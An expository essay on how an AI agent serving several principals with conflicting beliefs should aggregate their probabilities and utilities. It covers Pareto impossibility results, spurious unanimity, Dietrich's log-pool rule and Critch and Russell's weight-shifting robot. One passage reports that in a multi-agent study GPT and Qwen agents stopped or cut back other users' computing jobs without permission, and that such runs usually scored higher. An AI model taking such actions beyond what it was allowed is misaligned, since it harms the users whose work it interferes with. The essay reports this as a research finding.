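*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura 2026) credits Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) with proving that this problem is general. If the principals' beliefs differ, an agent that maximizes expected utility and respects all their shared preferences must be dictatorial in some way. According to *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015), the agent must adopt either one principal's probabilities or one principal's utilities. If it must also be indifferent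 whenever every principal is, and prefer any option that someone prefers and nobody opposes, no suitable rule exists.

For example, suppose a ticket costs Ana 72 and pays her 100 if there is a flood. Ana is indifferent to buying it, and Ben is indifferent because it doesn't affect him. The agent must therefore be indifferent too, so if it gives Ana's interests any weight, it must put the probability of a flood at 0.72. By the same argument, a ticket that costs Ben 2 and pays him 100 if there is a flood requires a probability of 0.02 if the agent gives Ben's interests any weight. The agent can avoid this contradiction only by ignoring Ana's interests or Ben's.

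The argument works just as well if Ana says 0.72 and Ben says 0.71. Danan and colleagues found in 2016 that if principals have vaguer beliefs, each represented by a set of probabilities, the agent can count everyone's interests as long as the sets overlap. Nakamura shows that a small disagreement can still force the agent to ignore someone if people find some distributions more plausible than others. In his model, each person gives every distribution a penalty, which is zero for the most plausible. The agent's penalty for a distribution must be at least as large as each principal's penalty multiplied by that principal's weight. The agent has to give some distribution a penalty of zero, so every principal with a positive weight must give that distribution zero too. If Ana thinks 0.40 is most plausible and Ben thinks 0.41 is, the agent must ignore one of them, even if each considers the other's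 figure almost as good.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Most writers conclude that the agent shouldn't respect every shared preference, usually because giving up consistent choice would be worse. Mongin gives a more direct argument in the 1997 paper that introduced "spurious unanimity". He imagines that an international organisation will pay for a bridge from a poor country to a rich neighbour, and that everyone in the poor country wants it. Some expect the bridge to bring in goods and people that will end a way of life they consider backward. The others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience.

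Mongin thinks their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build, though he doesn't conclude that it should refuse. On his view, a preference isn't a reason in itself, so the organisation has to look at people's reasons for their preferences, and these conflict. Such cases aren't rare. In the standard theory of expected utility, any two people who assign different probabilities and have opposite preferences between at least one pair of outcomes will agree about infinitely many options for opposite reasons.

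Sharing vague beliefs doesn't prevent this. In an example from Kurata and Nakamura, Ann and Bob both put the chance of some event between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform would give Ann 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and the reverse for Bob. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good, because the reform is better for Ann if the chance is 0.8 and better for Bob if it is 0.2. But their average utility from the reform is −20 whether or not the event happens, so an agent that had to share their indecision would be unable to choose the status quo even though it is better on average.

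Complementary ignorance, the problem from the last section, can mislead an agent even when the principals' aims are identical. *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2019) illustrates this with a card game. A drawn card has a 49 per cent chance of being red, a 49 per cent chance of being black and a 2 per cent chance of being the joker. Alice privately learns that it isn't black, and Bob privately learns that it isn't red. Each now gives the joker about a 4 per cent chance, so both would rather bet on an ordinary card. If they pooled what they know, they would be certain that it is the joker.

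The linear pool gives the joker 4 per cent. The log pool gives it 100 per cent if the agent lists red, black and joker separately, because Alice and Bob have each ruled out a different colour. If the agent lists only "joker" and "ordinary card", the log pool also gives the joker 4 per cent. Asking Alice and Bob to compare notes would solve the problem, but comparing figures once may not be enough in harder cases. Mongin conjectures that for any fixed number of exchanges, there is a case in which the remaining agreement is misleading.

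### Averaging beliefs and aims

In 2004 Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed requiring an agent to follow a shared preference only when the options depend on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. This excludes the film and the bridge. According to the summary in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024), an agent that maximizes expected utility must then use a weighted sum of the principals' utilities and a weighted average of their probabilities. Dietrich calls this linear-linear aggregation.

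The restriction does not exclude the card game, because Alice and Bob agree that the joker has a probability of 4 per cent. In a similar example from Dietrich, British voters all believe that leaving the European Union would harm the economy, but for conflicting reasons. Some think government advisers said it would and were right, while others think the advisers denied it and were wrong.

Linear-linear aggregation also handles new evidence badly, because the linear pool isn't externally Bayesian. Dietrich shows this with two gentlemen considering a duel. Not fighting is worth zero to both. The first will win if he is stronger, and the second will win if he is stronger or has a superior weapon. The first gives these three possibilities probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. They then learn that the second has no superior weapon.

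| | Utility if first wins | Utility if second wins | Value of duel before the news | Chance first wins after the news | Value of duel after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 1 | −5 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Second gentleman | 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear-linear group | 0.5 | −2 | −0.75 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Linear-geometric group | 0.5 | −2 | −0.74 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Before the news, the linear group gives the three possibilities probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the first gentleman wins should rise to 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, which makes the duel worth 0.83 × 0.5 − 0.17 × 2, or about 0.08. But when the group averages the gentlemen's new probabilities, it values the duel at −0.19. It would therefore have approved a plan to fight if there was no superior weapon, and then refused to carry it out.

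The linear-geometric group averages the utilities in the same way but uses the log pool for the probabilities, so its 0.01 is what Bayes' rule requires. Dietrich proves that this is the only kind of rule that meets three conditions, provided there are not exactly two possible states of the world. First, the agent must update by Bayes' rule when everyone learns that an event has happened. Second, its preferences must respond continuously to the principals' preferences. Third, if the principals agree on every probability, the agent must be indifferent whenever they all are, a condition Dietrich calls minimal Pareto.

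The proof starts with principals who share all their beliefs, in which case Harsanyi's theorem makes the agent's utility a weighted sum of theirs. Bayesian updating changes beliefs but not utilities, and any set of beliefs can be linked to a shared one by a few steps of updating or undoing an update, so the same weighted sum applies when the principals disagree. For probabilities, minimal Pareto amounts to unanimity preservation, and the log pool is the only pool that satisfies this condition together with those on updating and continuity.

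Raiffa's rule would also avoid the reversal, but Dietrich's conditions exclude it because they require the group's preferences to depend only on what its members currently believe and want.

The weakness of Dietrich's solution is that minimal Pareto protects the principals very little. This condition never applies to Ana and Ben, who disagree about the river, and an agent that uses the log pool can turn down a contract they both want even when their aims are identical. Dietrich conjectures that an agent can't combine Bayesian updating with Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's stronger condition unless one person's beliefs always prevail.

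Pivato and Tchouante doubt that one theorem should settle both questions. How much each principal's interests count is an ethical question, while the right pool depends on people's evidence. They address the ethical question using events to which almost everyone gives the same probability. Ana and Ben disagree about the height of the river, but if somebody measured it to a tiny fraction of a millimetre, both would give each possible last digit about one chance in ten. If the agent has to respect only the principals' shared preferences about bets on ever finer digits, its utility must still be a weighted sum of theirs, but it can pool probabilities in any way. An agent that has already chosen its pool on the evidence can therefore keep that pool and ask the principals only about the weights on their interests.

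### Priority for the better predictor

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, takes the opposite approach. He keeps every shared preference and drops the requirement that the agent have one set of beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, present the same result with an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. The whole cake is worth 30 to either of them and half is worth 20. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green, though neither cares about the colour.

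If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

A robot that gives Alice's utility a fixed weight r cannot follow this policy. Once it sees the cake, giving it all to Alice is worth 30r, giving it all to Bob is worth 30(1 − r), and halving it is worth 20. The robot therefore halves the cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise gives it to the same person whatever the cake's colour. Critch and Russell also check the ties at r = 1/3 and r = 2/3, where at least one of Alice and Bob still does worse than with the bet.

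A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. Since the agent can choose between policies at random, the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex shape. Every Pareto-optimal policy lies on the outer edge and maximizes w₁ × (Alice's expected utility) + w₂ × (Bob's), for some weights fixed at the start. Working backwards from the last decision, Critch and Russell show that the agent must choose each action to maximize

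w₁ × P₁(observations so far) × E₁ + w₂ × P₂(observations so far) × E₂

P₁ is the probability of the agent's observations given its actions, under Alice's original beliefs. E₁ is Alice's expected utility from the action under her updated beliefs, assuming the agent follows the same rule afterwards. P₂ and E₂ are defined the same way for Bob. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's weighted sum.

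Otherwise the weights move. Rescaled to sum to one, Alice's new weight is

w₁P₁ ÷ (w₁P₁ + w₂P₂)

This is the same formula as Raiffa's rule. With equal starting weights, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9, which is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. But Raiffa's weights determine how much to believe each person's forecast, while the weights here also determine how much each person's interests count. The agent behaves as if either Alice or Bob is right about both the world and what to want. Critch suggests that a person who reasoned this way might feel they were discovering an answer to a moral question.

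An agent that shifts priority like this can't separate how well people forecast from how much their interests count. Suppose Ana and Ben's agent has one day of a hired worker's time to give away each year. The day is worth 30 to a person who gets all of it, or 20 to each if they share it. Ana thinks the probability of a high gauge reading is 0.80, and Ben thinks it is 0.20. If the worker goes to Ana when the gauge is high and to Ben when it is low, each expects 24, which is better than the 20 from sharing.

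Suppose Ana and Ben each repeat their forecast every year, regardless of earlier readings, and the gauge reads high five years in a row. Each high reading multiplies the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's by four, so after five years it is 1,024 to 1. In the sixth year the gauge reads low, as Ben expected, but the worker still goes to Ana. By then, the agent would also put a trivial convenience of Ana's ahead of almost anything Ben needed. Ben agreed to this at the start because he thought the chance of five high readings was about 1 in 3,000.

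### Secrets, quitting and lying

Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Without this assumption, Alice should wonder whether Bob has seen the cake being made. The 27 that each of them expects might then be another case of complementary ignorance. Critch suggests that Alice could trade some of her weight for Bob's information, but he has no procedure for doing this.

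However, shared knowledge doesn't solve the problem for an agent that must use a single set of beliefs. Mongin and Pivato describe work by Nehring (2004) and by Chambers and Hayashi (2014) that requires the agent to follow a shared preference only if everyone knows that it is shared, knows that the others know, and so on. If the agent also prefers any option that turns out better in every state, it can meet even this weak requirement only if the principals start from the same probabilities for the events concerned.

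The principals must also stick to the agreement after one of them has lost. When Bob sees a red cake, he would much rather dissolve the partnership than let Alice have all of it. If either can then demand half, the bet is worthless and both are back at 20. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts depend on people's willingness to honour them. Pareto optimality does not guarantee that each principal does better than they would alone, because a robot that always gave Alice the whole cake would also be Pareto-optimal.

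Critch also warns that principals may lie about their beliefs. Suppose the robot starts with equal weights, Alice believes the cake is red with probability 0.75, and Bob honestly reports 0.45. If Alice reports her true belief, the robot halves a red cake and gives Bob all of a green one, so she expects 0.75 × 20 = 15. If she claims 0.95, the robot gives her all of a red cake, and she expects 22.5. Her lie reduces what Bob expects from 25.5 to 16.5, which is less than he would get from always sharing. Critch leaves this problem for future work.

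### Whether an agent owes people their bets

Dietrich's agent would halve the cake, while Critch and Russell's would settle the bet. Settling it respects what Alice and Bob both want, and both know that they disagree. Refusing may also make them less willing to share an agent. Critch worries that countries that can't agree on how a shared AI should act might race to build their own, and he hopes that sharing will appeal to them more if each expects to gain, given its own beliefs.

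But Alice and Bob both expect to gain from the bet only because they contradict each other. Their expected values add up to 54, while the whole cake is worth 30 whatever its colour and two halves are worth 40. The bet therefore reduces their total by 10 for certain, and someone who cared about both of them could see this without knowing anything about cakes.

Mongin and Pivato consider a similar rule that favours whoever gave the actual state the highest probability. They suggest in its defence that good predictors probably prepared better and deserve a reward. But poor predictors may need help because they probably prepared worse, and perhaps nobody's share should depend on being right, or lucky, about the facts. Mongin and Pivato leave the question open.

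Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed a test in 2014 that helps to identify bets. Under this test, a shared preference counts only if there is some single probability at which everyone would gain.

| Choice | Probability at which one person gains | Probability at which the other gains | Does one probability suit both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the film | Comedy above 2/3 | Comedy below 1/3 | No |
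| Bet on the cake instead of halving it | Red above 2/3 | Red below 1/3 | No |
| Fight the duel | First gentleman wins, above 5/6 | First gentleman wins, below 1 | Yes |

The duel passes the test because the second gentleman doesn't mind dying, so both gentlemen would gain at a probability of 0.9, the first by 0.4 and the second by 0.1. The bet against the joker also passes, so the test can't replace asking people what they know. It does reject the film and the cake, where the principals can gain only by betting against each other.

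Economists have the same argument about financial markets, where some want regulators to restrict trades that happen only because the traders' beliefs differ. Crès and Tvede replied in 2018 that a regulator who deals consistently with several related trades may have to allow all of them, including the speculative ones.

An agent should probably settle a bet if the principals ask for it, have shared their evidence and can bear to lose the stake. But it shouldn't treat every disagreement as a bet on how much their interests count from then on. A limit on the weights would prevent the worst results. If neither person's weight could exceed 0.75, Alice and Bob would still expect 27 each from the cake, and Ben would keep a quarter of the weight after any number of high readings. The limit gives up some gains that both principals expect, but this seems a small loss compared with abandoning one of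 them. If a third person would bear the loss from a bet, the two principals' agreement is not enough.

### One shared agent or one each

If the principals can't agree on how a shared agent should treat them, each can use a separate one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured the resulting loss by testing up to five language models in 77 scenarios where several users needed the same limited resource. One arrangement used a single agent for everyone, and another gave each user their own agent and let the agents message one another. The table gives the results for two of Anthropic's models, as percentages of the best possible outcome.

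| Setting | Opus 5: shared agent | Opus 5: one each | Sonnet 5: shared agent | Sonnet 5: one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Programmers sharing a queue for software changes | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Urgent patients at a full clinic, details arriving over several calls | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |

In a fourth setting, where assistants arranged group meals and trips, the shared agent honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered without reading it first. On the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

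Much of the shared agent's advantage seems to come from having a single order of priorities. When Paliskara and colleagues added a leader to the computing teams and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the shared agent. In the software queue, a leader who announced the release manager's priorities and dropped the last change raised both models to 97 per cent. Clear instructions also raised Opus 5's teams to 95 per cent across all the clinic scenarios, compared with 84 per cent for the shared agent. Principals who agree on priorities may therefore be able to keep separate agents.

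The experiments don't show what those priorities should be, since the researchers set the value of each job themselves. The users also wanted different things but did not hold conflicting forecasts. A high total can hide unfair treatment. On the computing budget, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher.

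Designers of shared agents need a way to set the priorities. *Harness-MU* (2026) treats a language model that serves many users as an agent with several principals. The agent jointly chooses its own actions and its reply to each user, within privacy rules and the organisation's hierarchy. A hierarchy is a practical source of priorities inside a company, but Ana and Ben don't have one, so they must agree on the priorities themselves.

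### Keeping facts and aims apart

The agent should ask Ana and Ben separately what they expect and what they want. A single answer such as "lay the sandbags" mixes the two and can hide that they agree for opposite reasons. Ana and Ben should then share their evidence and answer again. The agent can then pool their probabilities by whichever rule suits the evidence and take a weighted sum of their utilities, using weights that both accepted before the river rose.

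If both people still want an option that fails this calculation, the agent should look for a single probability at which both would gain. If it finds one, it has little reason to overrule them about their own money. If it doesn't, they are betting against each other, and the agent should tell them so and then ask whether they want to go ahead. They should put any bet in writing, with a fixed stake and a date, so that each knows how much they could lose and the winner gains no influence over anything else.

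An agent that drops its own plans when expected news arrives, as the linear group did with the duel, is probably averaging the forecasts again after each piece of news. The agent can check whether forecasting success has affected how much each principal's interests count by recalculating recent decisions with the original weights on those interests. If forecasts become more extreme once they affect those weights, that suggests somebody is lying to gain influence. If principals keep trying to leave after losing, the agent has been settling bets they never really accepted.
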